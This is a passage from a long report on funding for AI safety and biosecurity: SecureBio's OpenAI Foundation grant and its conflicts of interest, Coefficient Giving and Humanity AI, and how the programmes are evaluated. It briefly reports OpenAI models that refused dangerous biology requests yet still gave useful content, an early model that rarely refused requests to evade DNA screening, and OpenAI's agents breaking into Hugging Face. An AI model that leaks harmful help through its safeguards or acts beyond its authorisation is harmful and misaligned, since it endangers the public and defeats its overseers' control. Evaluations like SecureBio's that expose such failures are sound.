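Kaufman discussed the main objections to the grant on the day SecureBio announced it. One is that SecureBio's AI team, which evaluates models, might soften its criticism of OpenAI to help the Detection team get more money later. The foundation makes the grants, but its board is almost the same as the company's.

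Kaufman replies that the two teams have separate leaders, budgets and goals. He says SecureBio keeps the grant in its own account and can spend it only on detection, and that nobody in Detection reviews the AI team's reports before they come out. An auditor could check the account but could hardly find out whether an evaluator had softened a report's wording. Kaufman also says that he talked at length with the AI team before accepting the grant, and that its members repeatedly encouraged him to take it because they didn't expect it to affect their work. Their own prediction can't settle whether it will.

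Kaufman's best evidence is a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The AI team tested the model in April 2026 and published the report while the foundation was still considering the grant, and the team's leaders knew about the application. SecureBio found that the model sometimes refused a dangerous request and then gave much of the answer. When evaluators asked for a plan to design a protein with possible harmful uses, the model refused in every run but still scored points for useful content.

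The report is milder than Kaufman's account of it. He calls the safeguards "illusory" on these tests, while the report's summary describes the model's refusals in open conversation as "relatively robust". The difference shows how much freedom an evaluator has in choosing which finding to stress. It doesn't prove that SecureBio softened anything, because the summary covers more than the tests Kaufman had in mind.

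SecureBio also reported weaknesses in two later OpenAI models in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Model | When SecureBio published | Weakness reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | While the grant was pending | Some refusals still contained useful answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before it announced the grant | Refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models |
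| GPT-6.2 Astra | After it announced the grant | With outer filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests to evade DNA screening; previous test versions refused them all |

The report on GPT-6.2 Astra is the most reassuring, because the grant was already in place and SecureBio presented the weakness near the top as its most consequential finding. But OpenAI had already fixed the problem, and its full production safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so publication probably did the company little harm. The 66% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse for OpenAI and comes near the end of SecureBio's post, after the results on what the model can do.

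So the AI team hasn't gone quiet, but three reports are too few to rule out a gradual drift towards generous assessments, which Kaufman considers the real danger. He promises to speak out, and resign if necessary, if anybody uses Detection's funding to pressure the AI team. That wouldn't help against drift, which can happen without pressure, but a comparison across companies might. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports the results of one safeguard test on 52 models from ten developers. Outsiders could check whether SecureBio describes a poor score from OpenAI as bluntly as the same score from a company that gives it no money.

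SecureBio has ties to OpenAI that are closer than this grant. OpenAI covered the costs of SecureBio's GPT-5.5 evaluation, so that money went to the team judging its model. AI companies also decide who may test a model before its release, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. An evaluator who annoys them may be refused access next time, which worries Kaufman more than any payment does.

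In its published rules, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results and promises to disclose who paid. Developers see reports in advance so that they can point out confidential information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, describes its policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Readers can hold an evaluator to such rules, but the companies still control access. Kaufman would prefer a law requiring companies to give evaluators access.

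The conflict of interest is greater at the AI Safety Fund, because the fund pays directly for tests of AI models and the companies' industry body manages it. The conflict is smaller at the Alignment Project, where a government institute acts as an intermediary between the companies and the researchers.

Kaufman says that if SecureBio had also turned down other funders with links to AI companies, it would have found it extremely hard to raise enough money. It would probably have had to greatly shrink the work or switch to something less valuable that the remaining funders wanted.

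### Could better defences lead to weaker safeguards?

Safety equipment can encourage people to take risks. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely, and an AI company might let its models answer more questions about viruses if it believed somebody would detect an engineered outbreak early.

Kaufman accepts the logic but thinks the effect is small. The grant would bring earlier warning of an attack but wouldn't prevent all the harm, and it covers only one of several routes to a biological disaster. It wouldn't help against a toxin, for instance, because toxins don't spread from person to person. He also says companies have much stronger reasons to keep their safeguards, including their reputations, the law and moral pressure. Finally, he argues that anyone who thought the side effect outweighed the benefit should support work that frightens others into action by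 visibly increasing the danger, which he considers a terrible idea.

None of these replies is evidence, though the point about scale is convincing for a grant of this size. The last argument applies only to the extreme version of the objection. A company could still relax its safeguards a little and cancel part of the benefit, but the grant would be worth making even then.

Kaufman's reply about reputation and the law is his weakest. When a critic pressed him, he agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and said reputation and the law would not be enough to keep it from very dangerous work, because the commercial pressure to move fast was stronger. He still thought the grant was far too small to affect that balance. He is probably right, but this defence is less comforting than his first, because it means the safeguards may weaken with or without the grant.

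If a company did relax its safeguards for this reason, it might leave traces, such as a safety report that cited better outbreak detection as grounds for letting a model give more information. OpenAI has also given a public assurance that its defensive work adds to its safeguards. It did so in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which announced access to its GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and American government partners who work on biological defence.

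The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how easily a layer of protection can be lost from one model to the next. Nothing links that lapse to the grant, and OpenAI corrected it after SecureBio raised it. But if a company began to relax its safeguards, outside evaluators would be among the first to notice, so society has more to lose if they become too reluctant to criticise.

The objection carries more weight for larger programmes that are closer to a company's products. OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak package gives defenders of essential services cheap access to the company's security models. OpenAI could later argue that it can safely release a model with strong hacking skills because the defenders already have one. The safety of that release would depend on how many hospitals and water suppliers had repaired their systems, which the value of the package doesn't show.

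### Does the grant give OpenAI political cover?

Kaufman's biggest concern is that OpenAI will point to the grant when people ask it to do something costly, such as delay a model. He doesn't claim to know how to prevent this, but he asks people to reject the excuse, keep up the pressure on all the leading AI companies and campaign for regulation. He also thinks the grant will do little for OpenAI's image because many people dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction, and that free museum tickets for local children would do more.

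The publicity argument is doubtful. When OpenAI, the company, gave one of its small policy grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Scientific American ran a headline about OpenAI's efforts to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons. SecureBio's grant is about 240 times the average cash award in that round, so it could surely bring good publicity too.

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab gives its corporate partners a similar benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing no cash, yet Stan's headline names both. Their help may be valuable, but the public can't tell from such an announcement how much it costs them.

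Disclosing the funder makes this sort of cover less effective. When SecureBio announced the grant, it named its funder and described the restrictions, so readers can take them into account. By contrast, Futurism's *Open Secrets* reported that organisers at several child-safety charities had thought the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was a grassroots group and were shocked to learn that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it.

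Kaufman points out that the foundation, not the company, made the grant. Critics doubt that the distinction matters much. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*, Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The company deserves credit for the grant only if the foundation isn't independent of it, and in that case regulators should weigh the grant against everything else OpenAI could do to reduce the danger, including changes to its own models. The $17.2 million is about 0.01% of the value of the foundation's stake in the company at the end of 2025.

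## Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI, two philanthropic approaches

Coefficient Giving and Humanity AI both think society shouldn't rely on AI companies to protect it, but they fund different work. Coefficient, a large American grantmaker, expected to spend more than $100 million in 2026 on defences against biological threats. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, awarded the first $8 million from its shared fund in May 2026, mainly to groups that study, report on or campaign about AI in workplaces, schools and public life.

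### How Coefficient ranks causes

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started Coefficient Giving in 2011. It was first called GiveWell Labs, then Open Philanthropy, and took its present name in 2025 as it began to handle more money from other donors. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it has given away $7 billion, most of it the couple's, and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. That total covers all its causes, including global health and the welfare of farm animals.

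When Tuna began giving, people often advised her to follow her passions. She told the Associated Press, in an interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried, that if every major donor did this, philanthropy would miss some of the biggest opportunities to help others. Coefficient instead looks for large problems that few other people are working on and that more money could help solve.

A funder can compare such problems by estimating the expected benefit of a grant, which is the possible benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. Suppose that $10 million spent on cleaning the air in public buildings had a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill 50 million people. The expected benefit would be 5,000 lives saved, at $2,000 each. A health programme that was certain to save 2,000 lives for the same money would cost $5,000 per life. The air programme would therefore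 rank higher, even though it would almost certainly not prevent a pandemic.

These numbers are invented, but they show both the method's appeal and its weakness, which is that the result depends on a chance too small for anyone to measure directly. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected benefit would be only 50 lives, at $200,000 each, and the health programme would be far more cost-effective.

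Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of reasoning led the organisation to AI safety about ten years ago. It saw a small chance that AI would shape everything, and thought the stakes justified attention even though the subject seemed weird to other people.

In a public debate in July 2026 with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, Berger explained how he judges such grants. Asterisk, which discloses that it receives funding from Coefficient, published an edited record of the debate as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger compared much of Coefficient's work to venture capital, where perhaps 1% of investments produce all of the portfolio's value. Coefficient looks for the successes and examines them closely, and doesn't expect every project to deliver what it promised. It also puts a lot of money into health charities with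 well-measured results, partly because the measurements help a funder learn when its work is failing.

### What Coefficient has funded outside the models

Open Philanthropy's list of grants, which predates its change of name to Coefficient Giving, includes 16 that probably date from 2024 or later, judging by their titles and order. They total $29.7 million. Fifteen come from its biosecurity programme, and one, to Global Shield, comes from its programme on AI risks.

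| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Detection of unknown pathogens, and general support | $7.4 million in two grants |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Biosecurity fellowships, policy work and running costs | $6.7 million in two grants |
| The Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support | $5.1 million |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | $4.6 million |
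| Global Shield | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks | $2.3 million |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | General support | $0.9 million |
| University of Pretoria | Study of far-UVC light | $0.75 million |
| University of Utah | Antiviral drugs against henipaviruses | $0.43 million |
| Six others | Mostly policy work, meetings and training | $1.5 million |

Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air and seems to be much safer for people in the room than the ultraviolet light hospitals have long used. Blueprint Biosecurity works on it too, and on better protective equipment.

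About two-thirds of the $29.7 million went to policy, advocacy and training. The other third went mainly to detection, clean air, protective equipment and medicines. That share is a little too high, because SecureBio also tests AI models and could spend its general support on that work. A small policy group can be good value if it persuades a government to spend a hundred times the group's own budget, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether the government would have spent the money anyway.

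The budget has since grown. By March 2026, the biosecurity fund had given over 140 grants and $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the fund's own page. The more than $100 million planned for 2026 would equal well over a third of that total. Coefficient Giving said the spending was a response to the danger of viruses engineered with AI tools and of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise.

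Part of the money was available through an open call, which closed on 11 May. Anybody could apply, including individuals without an institution. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists clean air and protective equipment, safeguards for AI and biotechnology, policy, and efforts to bring people into the field. Some of the example projects were about AI models, including an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards, and a test of whether models can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. So the biosecurity total, like the OpenAI Foundation's resilience total, covers both protection of society and work on models.

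In 2026, Coefficient also opened a call closer to Humanity AI's interests. According to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), it offered $10 million to $30 million for projects to improve people's health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might reshape. Single grants could range from under $100,000 to $10 million and could fund research, institutions or policy work. However, the call focused on health and incomes rather than on how AI affects public debate.

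### Money that depends on AI company shares

Most of Coefficient's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of a couple whose fortune was made at Facebook. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, more than twice what those donors had given the year before.

Much of the future money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Smith expected the two main channels for the money to be Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and the OpenAI Foundation.

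In September, Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations. Her example was Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Coefficient comes to rely on donors from AI companies, the investigators' salaries will partly depend on the share prices of the companies they investigate, or of those companies' rivals.

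One of the two listings has now happened. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A month earlier, the company had promised 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, to a public benefit fund. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund, but hadn't said how it would spend the money.

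If a donor keeps the shares, the charitable budget rises and falls with one company's share price. If Anthropic's share price halved after a serious accident with one of its models, the fund would lose about $37 billion just when hospitals and governments most needed help to prepare for the next accident. The link is more useful in a boom, because rapid progress in AI would probably bring more danger and more money to deal with it.

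The shares also give donors a reason to dislike some findings. If a safety group's report led Anthropic to delay a model, the share price might drop, leaving the donors with less to give to their other causes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that its donors from the company are a collection of individuals. That makes it harder for any one of them to pressure Coefficient, but they would all lose money on the same bad news. They could reduce the problem by selling their shares early, spreading the proceeds across other investments and funding safety groups several years in advance.

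Reich doubts that the money will arrive as fast as Ransohoff expects. In the debate with Berger, he said wealthy people have tended to give away only about 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $400 billion in assets would yield $6 billion a year instead of $40 billion. He particularly dislikes donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but let the money sit for years before it goes to any cause. Berger thought these funds paid out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that published averages are about 15% to 20%, but said some people leave their money untouched for a lifetime. He also saw a case for faster giving, since donors who believe that AI will end scarcity within a decade or two have little reason to save.

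An earlier windfall for effective altruism, the movement for using evidence to do the most good, ended badly when Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to the movement, from which Coefficient drew many early employees. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* points out that this time the donors' wealth comes from companies with real revenue. Fraud is therefore a much smaller worry, but a profitable company can still lose half its value.

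Berger advises donors who already have cash to spend it sooner, to fill gaps and build organisations that can use the larger sums if they come. The risk is that those organisations hire in expectation of money that arrives late.

### Humanity AI's ten foundations

Most of the foundations that started Humanity AI built their wealth before the AI boom. The best known, the Ford Foundation, has an endowment of $16 billion. A general fall in technology shares might hurt them, but how much they can give doesn't depend on any single AI company's share price.

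The MacArthur Foundation announced the coalition in October 2025 as a $500 million initiative over five years. The ten members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Each member promised to make grants in at least one of five areas:

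- democracy, including people's rights and freedoms
- education
- the humanities and culture, including the protection of artists' work
- labour and the economy
- security, which covers driverless cars and automated decisions about credit as well as national security.

MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave the decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders. Berger gives much the same reason for funding AI safety, since he doesn't want the companies to regulate themselves.

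Most of the $500 million may never be pooled. Members can make "aligned" grants, which each foundation chooses and pays for itself, or contribute to a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. MacArthur, for example, announced $10 million in aligned grants. The coalition's founding announcement doesn't break down the $500 million by route or by member. To check the total, an outsider would have to search ten foundations' grant lists and then decide which grants would have been made without Humanity AI.

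The pooled fund is easier to follow. In May 2026 the Ford Foundation announced "more than $18 million in new pooled grants", but $10 million of that was for a competition that hadn't opened. The remaining $8 million, 1.6% of the five-year pledge, consists of ten grants of $500,000 and $3 million for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society. The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund gave community groups six times as much in 2026, mostly to help them use AI.

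The ten $500,000 grants went to these organisations:

| Type of work | Recipients |
|---|---|
| Policy research and advocacy | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Council on Foreign Relations, TechEquity |
| Research with communities, and repair of digital harms | Distributed AI Research Institute, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice |
| Journalism | Pulitzer Center |
| Guidance for colleges | Student Defense |
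| Discussion among companies, academics and campaigners | Partnership on AI |
| Art, technology and collective memory | Kinfolk Tech |

AI Civics will start by bringing people together in public libraries to discuss how communities can influence the way companies and governments build and use AI.

Humanity AI chose these first recipients by invitation (fundsforNGOs, 2026). Its $10 million competition opened on 10 September 2026 to American nonprofits and to individuals sponsored by a nonprofit. Humanity AI (2026) limited it to education, work and culture, excluding the coalition's other two areas, democracy and security. Grants can last up to three years and range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the money will pay for at least ten projects and could pay for over a hundred.

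Applications closed on 21 October. Applicants had to show that the people most affected by the technology would set the goals and lead the work. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the examples of teachers who meet to write rules for AI in their schools and workers who challenge their employer's use of AI to monitor them. It excludes projects that mainly promote AI tools, teach people to use them, or do research without also helping communities to act. A university team that only wanted to measure how often scheduling software leaves a hospital ward short of staff would therefore be ineligible, but a nurses' organisation might get funding if it planned to use the results to negotiate new rules. Much of Humanity AI's pooled money will go towards building resilience in the broad sense rather than research on it.

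### Rare disasters or harms that have already begun

Coefficient's strongest argument for putting disasters first is that some of them, such as pandemics, can't be undone, whereas a school can cancel its contract for a bad AI tutor. Berger also argues that philanthropy should help people whom voters and markets neglect. When Smith asked why Coefficient didn't do more to protect American democracy, Berger replied that it does spend money in the United States, but that other problems have far fewer people working on them.

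Humanity AI's members can point to workers, artists and students who have to deal with AI now. Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* cites surveys in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and 55% wanted more control over its use in their lives. These figures are good evidence that people want a say, but weak evidence of how much harm AI is doing, because people may worry about the wrong thing or not notice when a credit-scoring system treats them unfairly.

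One criticism of Coefficient is that its priorities depend on guesses. Reich said that a funder trying to make evidence-based bets about events centuries away is mostly guessing. This criticism is weaker for biosecurity, where the danger could come within a few years, but the air-cleaning example shows how much a guess about probability can change the answer even there. Berger responds that Coefficient's early bets on AI safety now look "quite prescient". The break-in at Hugging Face does support Coefficient's old worry about AI systems acting outside human control, but it is much less useful for estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic. A fair test of Coefficient's foresight would also have to include the early bets that failed.

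Biosecurity is also less neglected than it was when Coefficient began working on it, five years before Covid-19. Few donors were interested then, but by the end of 2026 the British government and the OpenAI Foundation were funding it too. Biosecurity still needs more money, but by Coefficient's own test of neglect, the case for research on AI in courts, classrooms and workplaces is stronger than it was, because the largest new programmes have mostly not funded it. A few million dollars could still make a noticeable difference to that research.

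Berger's argument about people without a voice can also support some of Humanity AI's work. He defends Coefficient's funding of campaigns for more housing by arguing that the people who would move into the new homes don't live in the city yet and can't vote there. Students at poorly funded colleges can vote, but they have little influence over which AI products their colleges buy, and Student Defense's grant is partly for them.

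A foundation can support both approaches, as Packard has done by joining Humanity AI and giving to the AI Safety Fund. But they still compete for additional funding and for the time of the few people who know how to run good projects.

### Experts or affected communities

Coefficient has about 180 staff, whose research guides its donors. The Siegel Endowment argues that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future, and that this is a democratic challenge rather than a technical problem for engineers.

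How well each approach works depends on the subject. A nurse can tell a funder whether her colleagues still check AI-written notes, which a foundation researcher probably wouldn't know. But no community has experience of an engineered virus that doesn't exist yet, and local residents would struggle to decide how many read pairs a laboratory should sequence. In a pandemic, "the affected community" would also be most of the world. Humanity AI's competition is for American communities only, while Coefficient has paid for research in South Africa.

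Reich sees large-scale philanthropy as private wealth exercising public power with help from taxpayers, and thinks it deserves scrutiny even when the cause is good. In his example, Bill Gates watches a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, likes it and pays for a trial in American schools. Other people also have ideas about education but lack the money to test them in schools. Reich thinks philanthropists should pay for risky, long-term experiments and then ask elected governments to adopt the ones that work.

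Berger finds this too demanding. He regards a large gift as much like a small one, someone's attempt to improve the world according to their own idea of what is good, and doesn't think it needs the public's approval. He adds that democracy leaves some people out. The children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine have no vote in American elections, and their families can't pay enough to interest drug companies. Reich replies that people are free to have such ideals, but that this doesn't entitle them to tax relief and limited accountability in pursuing them.

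Reich's criticism also applies to Humanity AI. Ten foundations decided that the competition would cover schools, work and the arts, that research alone wouldn't qualify, and that projects using open models would get priority over those using closed ones. Communities set the agenda only within those limits. For example, teachers who thought the most urgent need was a careful study of how chatbots affect their pupils' reading would have to find another funder.

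Each funder could adopt some of the other's methods at little cost. Coefficient could ask hospital staff and teachers which protective measures they would use before funding their development, since masks won't stop an epidemic if nobody wears them. Humanity AI could pay researchers to measure the harms that communities report, so that a union negotiating over surveillance software would have figures to show the employer.

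## How the programmes have been assessed

Searches up to early December 2026 found no independent evaluation of AISI's grants, CIFAR's programme or the OpenAI Foundation's grants for resilience. The funders' own published accounts mostly give totals for projects, people and money. Surveys of AI specialists give some support to the AI Safety Fund's emphasis on testing models, but the most detailed survey excluded schools, courts and workplaces by design, so it can't show whether the other programmes' priorities were well chosen. AISI could estimate what its first grants changed by comparing the 20 winners with bids that narrowly lost, although 20 is too few for a precise answer.

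### What auditors and MPs have looked at

The National Audit Office, which checks the British government's spending on behalf of Parliament, lists its recent work on its *Science and innovation* page. The list includes audits of the science department's accounts but nothing specifically on AISI or its grants. An audit of accounts can show that a department recorded its spending properly, but not whether the research it funded, such as a study of AI in clinics, was useful in practice.

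The programme's size may explain why nobody has evaluated it. According to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), UKRI systematically evaluates programmes worth more than £20 million, and the budget for the systemic grants was less than half of that. UKRI also evaluates smaller programmes that are especially novel or contentious, and this one was arguably novel, since it was the first grant scheme AISI had delivered. But UKRI only ran the competition on AISI's behalf, so it may have seen evaluation as AISI's job.

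UKRI's routine monitoring covers grants below the threshold. Researchers report their papers, tools and effects on policy each year through a system called Researchfish, and UKRI publishes the results on its Gateway to Research website. If AISI's grantees report in the same way, this could eventually provide a fuller list of what the 20 projects produced. However, the list wouldn't show what the teams would have done without the money.

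The National Audit Office also describes evaluations that cover a whole research subject, which would suit small grants better. One research council evaluated £413 million of spending on industrial biotechnology this way, but the auditors found that UKRI's councils don't carry out such studies consistently. An evaluation of AI safety research could cover the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project together, and assess whether it made sense to shift the focus from society to AI models.

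Members of Parliament have paid more attention to AISI's work on models than to its grants. In May 2024, before AISI had awarded any grants, the Commons science committee praised its team but expressed "major concern" that it couldn't get access to companies' future models, Research Professional News reported. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to ask the AI minister about the break-in at Hugging Face, companies' voluntary commitments, and a possible conflict of interest at another public research funder, but didn't mention AISI's grants (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pressed for a date for a meeting with AISI in a letter that wasn't about grants either.

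### What the funders say about themselves

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by AISI's director, lists ten achievements. One is investment in the "broader ecosystem" of researchers, through programmes that had attracted thousands of proposals. The number of proposals is good evidence of demand for funding, but the review gives no results from the systemic grants, though the projects were less than a year old at the time.

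The later silence of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to excuse. In May 2026 its grants page still listed the 20 projects as in their "delivery period", although projects that started on time in February 2025 should have finished by February 2026. AISI presumably has most of the final reports by now. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so publishing even a two-page summary of each report would let other funders learn which ideas had failed.

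The arrangements for judging the projects were also internal. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) told applicants that programme officers from AISI and EPSRC would keep in regular contact with grantees, to increase the impact of the work and to give AISI an overview of it. These officers probably know the projects better than anyone, but after spending a year helping a project succeed, they are badly placed to judge whether it failed.

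A second phase would have shown outsiders which subjects AISI thought deserved larger grants. Without one, they can't tell whether AISI found nothing worth expanding or found several promising subjects but had no money for them.

Canada reports more regularly, but its figures also don't show whether anyone is safer. CIFAR's review of 2025 counts its projects, its spending and the more than 55 experts involved, according to Davidson. The programme's directors say the review shows that Canada has the expertise "to move the needle" on AI safety. The figures do show that CIFAR found willing researchers, which was one of the government's aims.

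The audit and evaluation branch of Canada's industry department, ISED, could evaluate the programme more independently. The branch is independent of CIFAR but not of the government, since ISED pays for the programme. It published its *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* in January 2025, when the safety institute was only two months old. Searches of ISED's published evaluations found none of the institute since then. CIFAR's agreement runs until March 2029, so an evaluation in 2027 could still influence how CIFAR spends the rest of the money.

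An outside review of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants would currently be difficult, because searches have found only one named recipient. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring, not how well its charity gives money away. Information about the AI Safety Fund's results comes mainly from the industry body that manages it. Humanity AI made its first pooled grants in May 2026, so it is too early to expect results from them.

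### A survey of 105 research areas

Funders that can't yet measure results can at least ask experts whether they are funding the right work. The most detailed attempt is *Expert Survey* by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

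Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average scores for importance and tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. Multiplying penalises areas that are important but hard to improve. Confidential computing, for instance, scored 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability, which gives about 15.7.

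The table shows the five areas with the highest scores and two others relevant to the UK programme. The last column gives examples from the UK's systemic grants and the 11 grants that the Frontier Model Forum announced for the AI Safety Fund.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Related grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | None clearly |
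| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | Faculty AI (AI Safety Fund) |
| Tests for deception and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | Apollo Research, in part (AI Safety Fund) |
| Oversight of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | Apollo Research (AI Safety Fund) |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (AI Safety Fund) |
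| Measuring how groups of agents behave | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | King's College London and Edinburgh (UK) |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | About 15.7 | Imperial College London (UK) |

The AI Safety Fund matches the survey well. Most of its second-round grants fund work measuring what AI can do, and six of the survey's ten highest-ranked areas are about better tests of dangerous abilities. The fund can't have been following the survey's results, though, because it opened its calls before the survey began. The fund's advisers and the survey's respondents probably read the same papers and share many worries.

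The survey also supports the UK's projects on interacting agents, since every area in its category for groups of agents ranked in the top 30. Its support for Imperial's project on confidential computing is weaker. Respondents thought the subject was very important but doubted that even $10 million would achieve much in two years, and Imperial's grant was at most £200,000 for one year. A grant of that size can still produce a useful design, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

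### How far to trust the rankings

Some of the scores come from very few people. Three respondents rated the importance of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Two gave it a 5 and one gave it a 4, for an average of 4.67. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the average would have fallen to 4.00 and the promise score to 17.33, and the area would have dropped from second place to fourteenth. The scores for overseeing agents and for detecting hidden abilities, which ranked sixth, are more reliable because they come from nine and 16 people respectively.

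O'Brien and colleagues say their published top 15 includes only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 scored below 4 for tractability. This doesn't affect the first ten places.

The survey's larger limitation is its selection of respondents. Most of the people invited had written papers that O'Brien and colleagues chose as examples of each area, and respondents then picked the categories they knew best. A researcher who tests models for hacking ability would therefore tend to rate that kind of test, and few people spend years on a subject they consider unimportant or intractable. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which is about what one would expect if people were rating their own work.

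O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but couldn't check for it because the survey was anonymous. Asking people about subjects they know has advantages, since a specialist in hacking tests may not know whether $10 million would help with confidential computing. But comparisons between areas are weak because different people scored each one, and some groups may have been more generous.

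The survey provides almost no evidence on AI in schools or courts, because it left out governance and "sociotechnical" work, meaning research on how people and technology affect each other. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance. The definition of severe harm also captures some dangers better than others. An engineered pandemic could easily kill more than 100 people, but a faulty system that led courts to make thousands of wrong decisions might never reach either threshold.

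The results are therefore not a reason for funders to stop paying for research on society. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that later surveys cover governance and sociotechnical work and also consult the public.

### What other experts recommend

A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing which parts of society need help. Experts assessed 24 risks and, across all of them, judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, which appears to present the same survey, says it covered 14 sectors.

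The programmes match this list unevenly:

- **Information.** Four of the UK's 20 projects mainly study information, and Canada is paying for work on disinformation and fake evidence.
- **National security.** Britain's 2026 package for biological and cyber defence is large, though little of it is for outside researchers.
- **Finance.** The UK programme's only project with an obvious focus on finance is AEGIS, on investment strategies. None of the AI Safety Fund's 11 titles mentions banks or markets.

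A vulnerable sector doesn't always need more grants. Finance looks like the clearest gap, but banks have their own money and regulators who can order them to test their systems. Charitable or public money may do more for a local council, which lacks the budget and staff for such tests, even if experts think banks are more exposed.

The experts also thought that practical safeguards would make AI's harms less severe. Even with these safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber-attacks, and inequality and unemployment. These probabilities seem less reliable than the ranking. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by the estimates is lower, but people who consider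 24 dangers one at a time may well overestimate each one.

Research agendas, which list important questions without ranking them, also tend to concentrate on the technology. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) puts research on societal resilience last and gives it about one page, compared with 11 pages on how to build trustworthy systems. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that AISI's 2024 call covered topics that leading AI scientists had given little attention. This counts in the call's favour, because a public funder can be most useful where the experts' own interests don't already attract money.

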